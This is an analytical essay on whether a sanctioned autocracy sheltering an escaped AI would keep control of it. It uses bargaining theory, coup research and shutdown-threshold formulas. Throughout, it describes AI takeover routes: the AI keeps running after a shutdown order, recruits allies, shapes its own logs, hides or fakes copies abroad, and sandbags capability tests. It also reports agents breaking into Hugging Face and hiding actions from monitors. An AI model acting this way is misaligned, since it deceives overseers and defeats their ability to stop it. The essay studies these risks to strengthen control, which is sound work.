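*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run by researchers at AISI, Oxford and elsewhere. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI arguing for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

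In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Opinions moved further when a persuader made more checkable claims, and this association was about as strong for false claims as for true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

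The experiments are only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will have no large lead in persuasion, since the participants were strangers with little at stake, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is a very small sacrifice. The head of state would have much more to lose and would have aides to argue with the AI. But he would also talk to it every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or make it grow. He could reduce the AI's advantage fairly easily by accepting only one page a day from it and having somebody check that page, but it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

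Taking over a state would also require hiding for years from people with reason to look, and giving orders that armed men obey. Neither set of experiments tested these abilities. The researchers also told the models what to do, so the results show skill but not what a model would attempt unprompted. Shulman told Patel that propaganda is no "magic weapon" and that people resist persuasion, so he counts persuasion as one tool among several.

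### From adviser to decision-maker

In the imagined autocracy, these arguments could combine as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Main argument behind it | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI gets goods past the sanctions, and the head of state starts reading its briefings | Shulman on immediate benefits | Ministry experts who can contradict it |
| 2 | It correctly warns him about a disloyal general, and he asks it about his other officials | Harari on the single ruler | Another source of information about them |
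| 3 | Ministries disband their teams and let it block payments and network traffic without approval | Kulveit and colleagues on replacing people | Rehiring, at the price of a weak year or two |
| 4 | The operators let it maintain the software that logs its own activity | Shulman on unnoticed loss of control | An inspection by engineers who don't use its tools |
| 5 | The head of state orders the AI stopped, and it keeps running | Kokotajlo on local allies | The guards at the two data centres |

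The fifth stage is the weakest part of the argument. The first four give the AI a great deal of influence without requiring anyone to behave very strangely. But until the fifth stage, the government can still send soldiers to cut the cables, so the AI has not yet captured it.

The AI could hold back a shutdown order sent over networks it runs. But one data centre is just outside the capital, and the head of state can drive there to give the order in person. He might still withdraw it once the payment system stopped, because of lock-in, which means depending on a supplier because leaving would do more harm than staying. Lock-in would seriously limit his freedom, although a desperate enough ruler could accept the damage.

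Otherwise the guards would have to refuse the head of state's orders. The AI would have to secretly recruit armed people who preferred it to the head of state, in a country where the ruler watches for this kind of conspiracy. This would be much easier if machines guarded the data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to have their own reasons for automating their security forces, so a host state might remove this obstacle itself.

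Cortés found tens of thousands of armed allies because the Aztecs had many enemies. The head of state has enemies too, probably including some of his own officers, and an AI that can read their messages could identify which of them to approach. But a general who accepted its help in a coup would expect to rule the country himself afterwards, and he might well do so.

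## A standing bargain, or control by the officials who run the AI

If a general took power with the AI's help and then ruled the country himself, the government that sheltered the AI would have lost control, but the AI wouldn't have gained it. Two further views allow for results like this. On the first, the host and the AI keep trading because each needs the other, and neither gives the orders. On the second, power passes to the officials who run the AI for the ruler.

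### How two sides divide what they gain

The sociologist Richard Emerson described mutual need of this kind in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He defined one party's power over another as the second party's dependence on the first. Dependence grows with how much a party wants what the other provides and shrinks with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Both parties can be highly dependent at once, so a host and an AI could each have a lot of power over the other even if neither made a threat.

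Emerson also listed four ways the weaker party can improve its position. It can want less from the stronger party, find another supplier, make itself more valuable, or join with others to cut off the stronger party's alternatives. The autocracy could drop some of its plans, download a published model, or offer the AI better chips. It could also help other governments hunt for copies of the AI abroad, but those governments want to destroy the copy it is hiding.

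Emerson's theory predicts who gains power but gives no amounts. The mathematician John Nash had published a way to calculate them in 1950. Suppose the arrangement produces 100 a year for the two sides to divide. (In the earlier examples each side had its own scale, but here both shares come out of one total.) The host takes its share as work for the ministries, and the AI takes its share as compute it can use for its own purposes. If the host's share is $x$, Nash's solution is the $x$ that makes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options as large as possible:

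$$(x - O_H)(100 - x - O_A)$$

The product is largest when the two gains are equal, so

$$x = \frac{100 + O_H - O_A}{2}$$

Say the host's outside option is worth 30 and the AI's is worth 10. That leaves 60 to split, and each side takes half of it on top of its outside option. The host gets 60 and the AI gets 40.

By the third year, with the ministries' experts gone, a break would leave the host government worse off than if it had never sheltered the AI, so its outside option is −20. The copy abroad has raised the AI's outside option to 30. The gain from staying together is now 90, and the shares become 25 for the host and 75 for the AI. Both sides have more reason to stay together than before, although the host's terms are much worse.

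Under the formula, the host loses half a point for each point its own outside option falls and half a point for each point the AI's rises. Of the 35 points the host lost, 25 came from running down its own ministries and only 10 from the copy abroad.

Nash assumed that the two sides bargain equally well. A host that could set the terms as the only buyer would have started with almost 90. If the AI negotiates as well as Carl Shulman expects, the host might have started with little more than 30. A host that gets 25 out of 100 has a poor deal but isn't captured, because it can still walk away, though it would lose 45 a year by doing so.

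### Deals small enough to keep

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed case for trading with AIs. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, write about AIs in general under American law. They start with a game in which humans and an AI with different goals each choose whether to attack the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control, and the AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals.

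| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, when they could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of two parties whose sensible choices leave both worse off.

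A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave nobody able to sue over it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people would keep a simple promise not to switch an AI off, since they would give something up by keeping it and get nothing in return. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for compute, and later sell another. An attack would end this trading. If a successful attack is worth 5,000 and each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the attack.

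The autocracy couldn't copy this directly, because its government would be the AI's customer and would also appoint the judges. But part of the idea doesn't need a court. If the AI delivers a week's work for a week's compute, either side can stop as soon as the other fails to deliver, and neither can lose much more than a week's work or compute.

The argument depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later benefits less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. With enough discounting, however, the total never reaches 5,000. If each trade counts for a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, an endless series is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, next year's trades must count for at least about 80% of this year's. A head of state who sees a one-in-four chance of losing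 power within the year wouldn't be patient enough. The payoffs are illustrative, so the exact limit means little, but autocrats under sanctions often have reason to plan only months ahead.

Even when both sides would do best by trading, each will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that commerce makes violence less likely, such as less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. Unlike those traders, however, AIs could copy themselves overnight. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves freely, or to keep their affairs private, because a sudden growth in AI power would upset the incentives to trade rather than attack. They also concede that trade offers no protection against an AI so powerful that it would lose nothing by attacking and people have nothing it wants.

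### A promise the AI can't make

The host and the AI may still fight even if both see that trading is better. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that rational states nearly always have some settlement that both would prefer to a costly war. An example from Salib and Goldstein shows why. If a fight would destroy 20% of everything and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

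Fearon therefore asked what could keep the two sides from agreeing. One answer is that each side has private information about its own strength and may gain by misrepresenting it. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it.

Using the shares calculated above, suppose the host gets 60 this year and expects 25 in every later year, whereas wiping the AI now would give it 30 every year. Both choices bring in 210 over seven years, so a government that looks further ahead does better to wipe the AI now. The AI would prefer to promise the host 35 in every later year and keep 65. But once the ministries have lost their experts, the AI can get 75, and nothing makes it settle for less. Even if it gave the host the entire 100 in the first year, a government that looks more than fifteen years ahead would still do better to wipe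 it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the general mechanism. The weaker side has to placate a temporarily stronger opponent with promises about the future. If the balance of power shifts far enough and fast enough, the side that was weaker is certain to want to break those promises. The stronger side foresees this and uses its power while it still has it.

The analogy with war fails in two ways. First, a state usually can't stop a rival's economy from growing, but the host causes much of its own decline and could prevent it by keeping its experts. Second, a host gains little by wiping the AI, while the attacker in Salib and Goldstein's game takes everything. Impatience therefore favours keeping the AI, whereas in their game it favours attack. Over five years, keeping the AI brings the host 160 and wiping it brings 150, so an ageing autocrat would probably keep it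 and leave the bad years to his successor.

An AI that expects an early strike has reason to hide its growth. It might deliberately do badly on the operators' tests of its skills, or say nothing about a copy of itself abroad. Salib and Goldstein warn that an AI could use privacy to hide its development of new capabilities, and that fights are more likely when the two sides can't judge each other's strength.

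However, a copy only gets the AI better terms if the government believes the copy exists. The AI would do best to hide its first copy while the government could still find and destroy it, and to reveal that it has copies once there were too many to find. It could also claim to have copies that don't exist, and the government would struggle to disprove this. A government that knows all this has reason to distrust even an AI that has never copied itself outside the government's facility.

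Foreign governments have a similar problem with the autocracy hosting the AI. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes to states competing over AI and finds a significant risk that one state will attack before a rival gets a system far beyond human ability. The autocracy can promise its neighbours that it will use the AI only for defence, but they have no more reason to believe that promise than the autocracy has to believe the AI's promises.

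### The Taliban and al-Qaeda

The Taliban's relationship with al-Qaeda before September 2001 shows that a group can ruin the state that shelters it without controlling that state. Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, moved from Sudan to Afghanistan in May 1996, a few months before the Taliban captured Kabul. Few other governments would have let him run training camps. The Taliban were fighting a civil war, and al-Qaeda gave them money and foreign fighters. On 9 September 2001, al-Qaeda killed Ahmad Shah Massoud, the most important commander fighting the Taliban.

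In Emerson's terms, each depended on the other. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, could have expelled bin Laden or handed him over, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1999 to make him do it. But he would have lost useful allies, and many of his supporters would have seen it as betraying a Muslim guest. Bin Laden publicly acknowledged Omar's authority, yet he kept threatening the United States in interviews after Omar had told him to stop. Al-Qaeda ran its own operations abroad but didn't run the Taliban's government. After the attacks of 11 September, Omar still refused to hand bin Laden over, and by December an American-led campaign had driven the Taliban from power.

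Nash's formula would have left out this danger because it covers only what the two partners can do to each other. A sheltered AI could expose its host to the same danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to attack it. If a sheltered model did the same to a foreign hospital or power grid, the host might be the last to find out, but the victim's government would probably still hold the host responsible.

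An autocracy would have more physical control over an AI it sheltered than the Taliban had over bin Laden, as long as no copy of the AI was running elsewhere. Its soldiers could shut down a data centre in minutes, whereas bin Laden had armed followers and could walk out of a camp, and arresting him might have started a fight inside Taliban territory. The Taliban also shared a religion and a war with their guests, so Omar had reasons to protect them beyond what they could do for him. A head of state would probably give up an AI more easily, unless the country could no longer run without it.

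### The people between the ruler and the machine

In the imagined autocracy, operators run the AI on the head of state's behalf. They type its instructions, maintain its software and see its answers first. Intelligence chiefs have gained power over rulers from a similar position, and the operators' position may be stronger because they can also change how the AI behaves.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize a state. It covers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and focuses mainly on the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

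The first route is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could replace officers and civil servants with systems that put his orders above the law. In the autocracy, this would strengthen the ruler against everyone except the people who set the system up, because an operator who writes the AI's instruction on whom to obey can also rewrite it.

The second route is a hidden loyalty, in which the AI appears to serve the state but secretly works for one person. It passes the usual tests because whoever built it designed it to. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is the head of an AI company, who could have one generation of systems build the same loyalty into the next. In 2025, Forethought judged that hiding a loyalty in a prominent system would be very difficult, partly because of the technical work involved. The autocracy has few engineers who could do that work,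 so it also has few who could detect a hidden loyalty.

The third route, exclusive access, gives a small group much better advice, strategy and hacking ability than anyone else has, and it requires no tampering. This route fits the autocracy best because the operators already decide who may use the model. They could ask it which commanders are unhappy and keep the answer from the head of state.

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided they could keep the others from intervening. Plotters often succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the military relies on a single AI for advice, and the plotters hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support. The autocracy's operators could do the same without hacking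 the AI. If it already writes the army's briefings, they could change what those briefings say.

This view assumes that the AI obeys the operators, even though it has already escaped one developer. That is plausible for some escaped AIs, since a model that got out while pursuing a task may still follow instructions from whoever is running it, and people who hold the weights can also retrain it. If the AI has lasting goals of its own, the operators are only its allies. Forethought expects that a coup carried out with an AI that only pretends to share its users' aims might succeed until the AI took power itself. In that case, the operators would be in control only until the AI replaced them.

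### An AI that can choose its patron

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) lists who might carry out a coup with an AI that a company uses only internally. It could be the AI itself, people with privileged access, people who have gained access without permission, or some combination of these. In a host state whose government is divided, the AI can form such a combination by offering its services to one faction.

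Under Nash's formula, a rival offer from an official would improve the AI's terms even if it had no copy abroad. Suppose the chief operator offers the AI 45 out of every 100 if it helps him replace the ruler. The AI's outside option rises from 10 to 45. If the ruler's outside option stays at 30, the ruler's share falls from 60 to 42.5. But the AI can only use the offer to bargain if the ruler knows about it, and the ruler would then have the chief operator arrested. The AI would do better to keep the offer secret and wait to see which side was winning.

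The chief operator also takes a risk by making the offer, because the AI could report him, win the ruler's trust and get a more cautious operator in his place. Any plotter risks being informed on, but this one would have to reveal his plans to a system that talks to the head of state every day. If the coup succeeded, the chief operator would face the commitment problem as the new ruler, with an AI that knew how he had come to power and had already abandoned one patron.

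The head of state can make such a deal harder with coup-proofing, measures that hinder a ruler's own forces and officials from removing him. He could give the two data centres to rival teams, put a different relative in charge of each, and have both answer the same questions. This requires staff he barely has. It also protects him only from the operators, since both teams would be running copies of the same model, and the copies might cooperate even if the relatives didn't.

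### States that run short of officials

All this assumes that the country has enough competent officials to stand between the ruler and the AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines what happens when a country lacks them. The paper covers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside a direct clash of great powers, and one part deals with the loss of control over AI.

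They argue that a long conflict takes money, staff and political attention away from a fragile state's administration, which makes AI an attractive substitute for people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. Each of these jobs gives an AI system information and permissions that it could misuse if it had hidden aims, and the officials who might have noticed the misuse are no longer there. Outsiders would also struggle to detect the problem, trace it to an AI and get into the country to stop it.

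Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative of their three subjects and don't try to quantify it. The effect also depends on weaker countries getting very capable AI. AI might instead strengthen a government's control by improving record-keeping and reducing corruption, and a government that kept people in charge of important decisions could still overrule it. They think much depends on whether AI helps officials supervise or replaces them.

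The argument about fragile states in long wars applies in a weaker form to the imagined autocracy, which has lost its engineers to emigration but still has a working police force. As the number of operators falls, each one who remains gains power over the head of state. If too few are left to check what the AI does, they lose power to it.

### Four questions of fact

Four things largely determine whether the host, the AI, neither of them or the operators end up in control: whether the host can stop the AI, replace it, see what it is doing, and keep the people who guard and run it loyal. The views predict different answers, which an observer could in principle check.

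| Question | Host stays in control | AI ends up in control | Standing bargain | Operators in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the host stop the AI? | Yes, and it is willing to | No, or it no longer dares to | Yes, at a high price | Only if the operators carry out the order |
| Can it replace the AI? | Yes, with its own experts and a published model | No | Partly, and a better replacement brings better terms | Yes, but the operators would run the new one too |
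| Can it see what the AI does? | Yes | No, because the AI shapes the reports | Well enough to check each exchange | The operators can, but the ruler can't |
| Can it keep its guardians loyal? | Yes | No, or machines have replaced them | Yes | No |

A host that can't replace the AI but can still do the other three things is like an unhappy customer. Disloyal guardians are more dangerous, because the head of state would rely on them to tell him whether he can still do those three things.

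## Whether the host can credibly threaten to cut the power

The imagined autocracy's head of state could have soldiers at the circuit breakers of both data centres within a few hours. But if the AI expected him to put up with almost anything rather than lose its services, it would have little reason to believe he would order them to cut the power.

Proposals for AI off switches tend to address whether people can stop a system, but not whether they would want to. The AI Kill Switch Act, which reached the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A government could comply with a rule like that without ever using that ability.

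### What it takes to stop an AI

In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that shutting off a rogue AI requires tracing the harm to the AI, finding the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for that hardware, and having some way to force the hardware off. He is talking about agents loose on the internet with nobody in charge of them.

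A host knows where its data centres are and has soldiers who can switch them off, but tracing harm to its source is much harder. If a secret weapons design turns up abroad, the culprit could be the AI, a careless official or a foreign spy, and the AI is also the government's best investigator of break-ins. Even a company with excellent engineers finds this work slow. OpenAI began reviewing its models' past activity after the Hugging Face break-in in July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

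Large AI companies have "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it, because their strongest systems run across many computers. The autocracy would only have to cut power to two buildings. Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even an AI far beyond human ability would have to obey the limits of computation and physics. However intelligent it became, it couldn't run without electricity. The power switch should therefore still stop any copy inside the two buildings, provided somebody uses it.

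### Threats that hurt the person who makes them

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a threat can fail even when the person making it has the power to carry it out. If carrying it out would also hurt him, the other side will believe the threat only if he would still have reason to act when the time came, or if he has arranged matters so that he no longer has a choice. Both sides can work out in advance that once the threat has failed to prevent the misbehavior, carrying it out may only hurt him.

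The host's threat resembles the nuclear threats in Schelling's best-known examples because carrying it out would damage the host's own country. However, a nuclear strike does not undo the attack that provoked it, whereas switching off a treacherous AI prevents whatever it would have done next. The host may therefore have a good reason to carry out its threat even after deterrence has failed, depending on what it would lose by doing so.

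### How sure the host has to be

Suppose the government has seen something suspicious and puts the probability that the AI is betraying it at $p$. Cutting the power costs it $b$, the value of the AI's work, and $D$, the disruption while the ministries find other ways of doing that work. If the AI is treacherous and the government does nothing, it will lose $L$. A share $q$ of this danger comes from copies elsewhere, which would carry on after a cut. On average, cutting the power saves $pL(1-q)$, so it is worth doing only if

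$$p > \frac{b + D}{L(1 - q)}$$

With $L$ set at 100, some invented values show how far the threshold can move.

| Host | $b$ | $D$ | $q$ | Cuts the power if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6% |
| Dependent | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Dependent, with copies abroad | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 120% |

No probability can exceed 100%, so the dependent host with copies abroad would never cut the power, even if the AI confessed. Its threat becomes empty once $q$ reaches 0.4. The early host could keep a believable threat until $q$ reached 0.94, and with half the danger abroad it would still cut the power at a probability of 12%. Copies abroad therefore do the most harm to a host that has already let the cost of disruption rise, as customers of an indispensable supplier tend to do.

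The threshold also determines how much suspicious behaviour the AI can get away with. Suppose the government initially sees a 2% chance of betrayal. An alarm would have to be about three times as likely to come from a treacherous AI as from an honest one to raise that estimate to 6%, and more than 70 times as likely to raise it to 60%.

Current monitoring tools would struggle to provide evidence that strong. Anthropic tested its monitors in ten trials on 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitors missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time, Axios reports. If a monitor caught half of all attacks, its alarms would be strong enough evidence for the dependent host only if it raised false alarms in fewer than about 0.7% of honest cases. The early host could accept a false-alarm rate of up to 16%. Good monitoring also uses scarce chips. OpenAI's *Pacing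 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covers.

The formula treats the government as one person with one set of interests. An autocrat who expected to die if the AI took over might set $L$ at 300, which would lower the dependent host's threshold from 60% to 20%. Or he might be more afraid of what crowds would do after a week without wages, and set $D$ higher than an economist would. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, though the ministries would keep losing staff while he waited.

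### Copies the host can't reach

Joseph's examples of where a rogue AI might run include foreign data centres, hijacked computers and anonymously rented servers. The host's soldiers can't enter any of these, and its government may not learn that a copy is there.

Tests give some idea of whether an AI could establish such copies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from AISI, the British institute that built the simulated company network, says that success rates in its tests of self-replication skills rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests use simplified tasks in controlled settings, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, but the figures predate the much stronger models of 2026. AISI's caveat should also reassure a host less than it does others, because a sheltered AI that works on getting round sanctions already has its host's help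 in dealing with companies abroad.

The host has to guess at $q$, and the formula shows how much a bluff could achieve. If a dependent government thinks there is a 50% chance that copies abroad carry 80% of the danger, and a 50% chance that there are no copies abroad, it should act as though $q$ were 0.4. That is just high enough that its threat to cut the power is not credible. With the same estimate, the early host would still cut the power at 10%.

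If the copies do exist, even a superpower has few ways to deal with them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three ways the United States might respond at short notice to a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The United States could explode nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics on the ground, shut down the internet, or release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power.

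Vermeer considered electromagnetic pulses from nuclear detonations, an internet shutdown, and programs that would hunt the AI, and found none of them reliable. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear detonations. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the operation for a first strike. The internet has more than a thousand exchange points and few central points of failure. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of its address system, but stored address records would keep most lookups working for about a day after those servers went down. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate. The hunter programs are still only an idea, and people might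 lose control of them too.

The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, because they wouldn't work worldwide. But Vermeer says they would probably be better where the targets are known. That supports the host's confidence in its ability to cut the power, as long as every copy of the system is in the country. Once copies are abroad, a mid-sized autocracy would have even fewer options than the United States.

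### Revenge, foreign enemies and disobedient guards

Copies that survive a power cut might also retaliate, for instance by publishing state secrets. Let $R$ be the damage a treacherous AI would do in revenge. The threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{b + D}{L(1-q) - R}$$

If copies abroad carry a fifth of the danger, the dependent host's threshold is 75%. If those copies would also retaliate with 20 units of damage, its threshold rises to 100% and the threat is useless. The same retaliation raises the early host's threshold only from 7.5% to 10%.

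A threat of revenge has the same weakness as the host's own threat. The copies could carry it out only after the data centres had lost power, and revenge wouldn't bring them back. It would also draw the attention of every government looking for the copies, so a sensible AI might prefer to keep them hidden. But the host can't be sure of this, and that uncertainty may be enough to make a frightened minister leave the power on.

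Other states could do harm without any help from the AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's crisis exercises feared hostile governments would take advantage while the United States was dealing with the cyberattack, and asked for ways to deter them. The autocracy would be more exposed than the United States, because cutting the power would switch off its main network defender, and any foreign intelligence service that learned of the cut would know when to attack.

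The guards also have to obey. If the guards at each site would independently carry out the order with a probability of 0.9, the chance that both sites lose power is 0.81. If the guards at the dam refuse, the copies there keep working and the AI knows that the head of state has turned against it.

Let $c$ be the probability that the order succeeds and $F$ the cost of a failed order. If a failed order achieves nothing, the threshold rises by

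$$\frac{F(1-c)}{cL(1-q)}$$

With $F$ at 20, $c$ at 0.8 and no copies abroad, this adds five percentage points to each host's threshold, raising the early host's from 6% to 11% and the dependent host's from 60% to 65%. With $c$ at 0.5, it adds 20 points, so the early host would wait until it was 26% sure. Unreliable guards can therefore keep even a host that hardly needs the AI from making a believable threat.

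Guards might refuse to cut the power because their wages arrive through the payment system. An officer ordered to black out a state data centre may also want to confirm the order by telephone, over a network that the AI protects. Participants in one of the RAND exercises foresaw this problem and asked for communications that a rogue AI couldn't have compromised.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

No government is known to have had to decide whether to cut the power to a rogue AI system it was sheltering. OpenAI came closest when it twice paused work on valuable AI systems in the summer and autumn of 2026. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

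| | After the Hugging Face break-in | After an escape in September |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access; two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models |
| Kept running | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, work on customer products | Teams of AI agents that tested the defences |
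| Restarted | One workload at a time; the largest run on 28 August | 1 October, without internet access |

OpenAI wrote of the "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pauses, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for its investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Its main rival, Anthropic, didn't stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. An operator can evidently give up something valuable for a while, even under commercial pressure.

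But OpenAI paused the work it could most easily spare. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the August pause "narrower than the word implies". OpenAI mostly stopped developing and testing future systems, while continuing to serve its customers. The autocracy's equivalent would be to stop training a better model while the existing one kept running the payment system. In the formula's terms, OpenAI chose cuts with a small $D$, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what a host with a large $D$ would do.

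OpenAI also acted when $p$ was close to 100%, since by late July it knew that its agents had broken into another company. In June, when staff had only an alert, they let the test continue, although stopping one test would have been far less disruptive than the pauses that followed. People may therefore wait for more certainty than the stakes justify, at least until they have had a bad experience.

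The September pause suggests that such an experience makes them more cautious. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI contained it. This was much less serious than the July break-in, yet OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and resumed it 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. By then, journalists and members of Congress were watching the company closely. A head of state who secretly shelters an AI would face no such pressure to stop it, and his foreign enemies would give him reasons to keep it running.

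The host would also have to decide when to switch the AI back on. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it might pause again. Before the restart, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed, and reached the live internet. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, reported that an earlier pilot review had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, the two organisations hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes. The decision to restart therefore rested largely on OpenAI's own judgement, and AI agents did much of the testing. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and a company or state that relies on AI this way loses some of its defences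 whenever it switches everything off.

### Lowering the cost of a power cut

A host can make its threat more believable by reducing the harm a cut would do to it, most directly through manual fallbacks. If the central bank kept a slower payment system that clerks could run for a month, $D$ might fall from 40 to 10. The dependent host's threshold would drop from 60% to 30%, or from 120% to 60% with half the danger abroad. That would make the threat usable again, although the copies abroad would remain. Smith and colleagues report that participants in every exercise wanted backups for critical infrastructure, and that the discussions also pointed to a need for manual ones. The host would have to pay clerks who have nothing to do in a normal year, and finance ministries tend to cut such jobs.

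The government could also cut off some of the AI's work and leave the rest running. Schelling noted that a threat too large to be believed may become believable if the threatener can divide it into smaller steps and carry out the first few. The technology for this exists at a small scale. Axios reports that Salesforce, an American software company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account. Salesforce claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

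Dividing a cut among services helps only if the ratio of loss to danger differs between them. If the ratio were the same for every service, each would have the same 60% threshold as the whole. The next table divides the dependent host's figures among three services, again using invented numbers and assuming no copies abroad.

| Service | $b$ | $D$ | Loss that a cut would prevent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
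| Weapons design | 4 | 2 | 30 | 20% |
| Network defence | 10 | 13 | 50 | 46% |
| Payments | 6 | 25 | 20 | 155% |
| All three | 20 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

A government that thought betrayal was 50% likely would stop the weapons work and the network defence but keep the payments running. That would remove four fifths of the danger with less than half the losses of a full cutoff. The calculation assumes that the three services are separate. If copies of one treacherous model do all three jobs, stopping two of them warns the copy running the payments, which the government can't do without.

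Participants in the RAND exercises also wanted targeted shutdowns, but they had no good list of which systems to unplug and couldn't estimate the wider economic effects of their emergency measures. They judged the US government poorly able to shut down machines such as robots and networked infrastructure. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines in case an attacker had already compromised the software. These are the opinions of a few dozen officials and analysts in two-hour games about a country that hadn't invited the AI in. A host would need the same list, but would have years to prepare it.

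### Drills and standing orders

The government could rehearse a power cut by switching off one data centre for a day every few months, seeing which ministries stop working, and fixing the worst problems before the next drill. Drills would also show whether the guards obey and whether anything is still running afterwards, as one of OpenAI's models was in July. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends regular exercises for AI developers and warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

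An announced drill gives the AI no reason to misbehave, so success proves little about what would happen in a real confrontation. Drills also become more disruptive as the host grows more dependent on the AI, which is when it needs them most. In the first month, a day without the AI would disrupt almost nothing. By the third year, it could stop pension payments, and the finance minister would have a strong case for postponing the drill. A host that hasn't held a drill by the time it is dependent will probably never hold one.

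Someone also has to decide in advance what would trigger a power cut. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. Without a threshold, the head of state would have to choose his value of $p$ during a crisis, surrounded by ministers whose departments depend on the AI.

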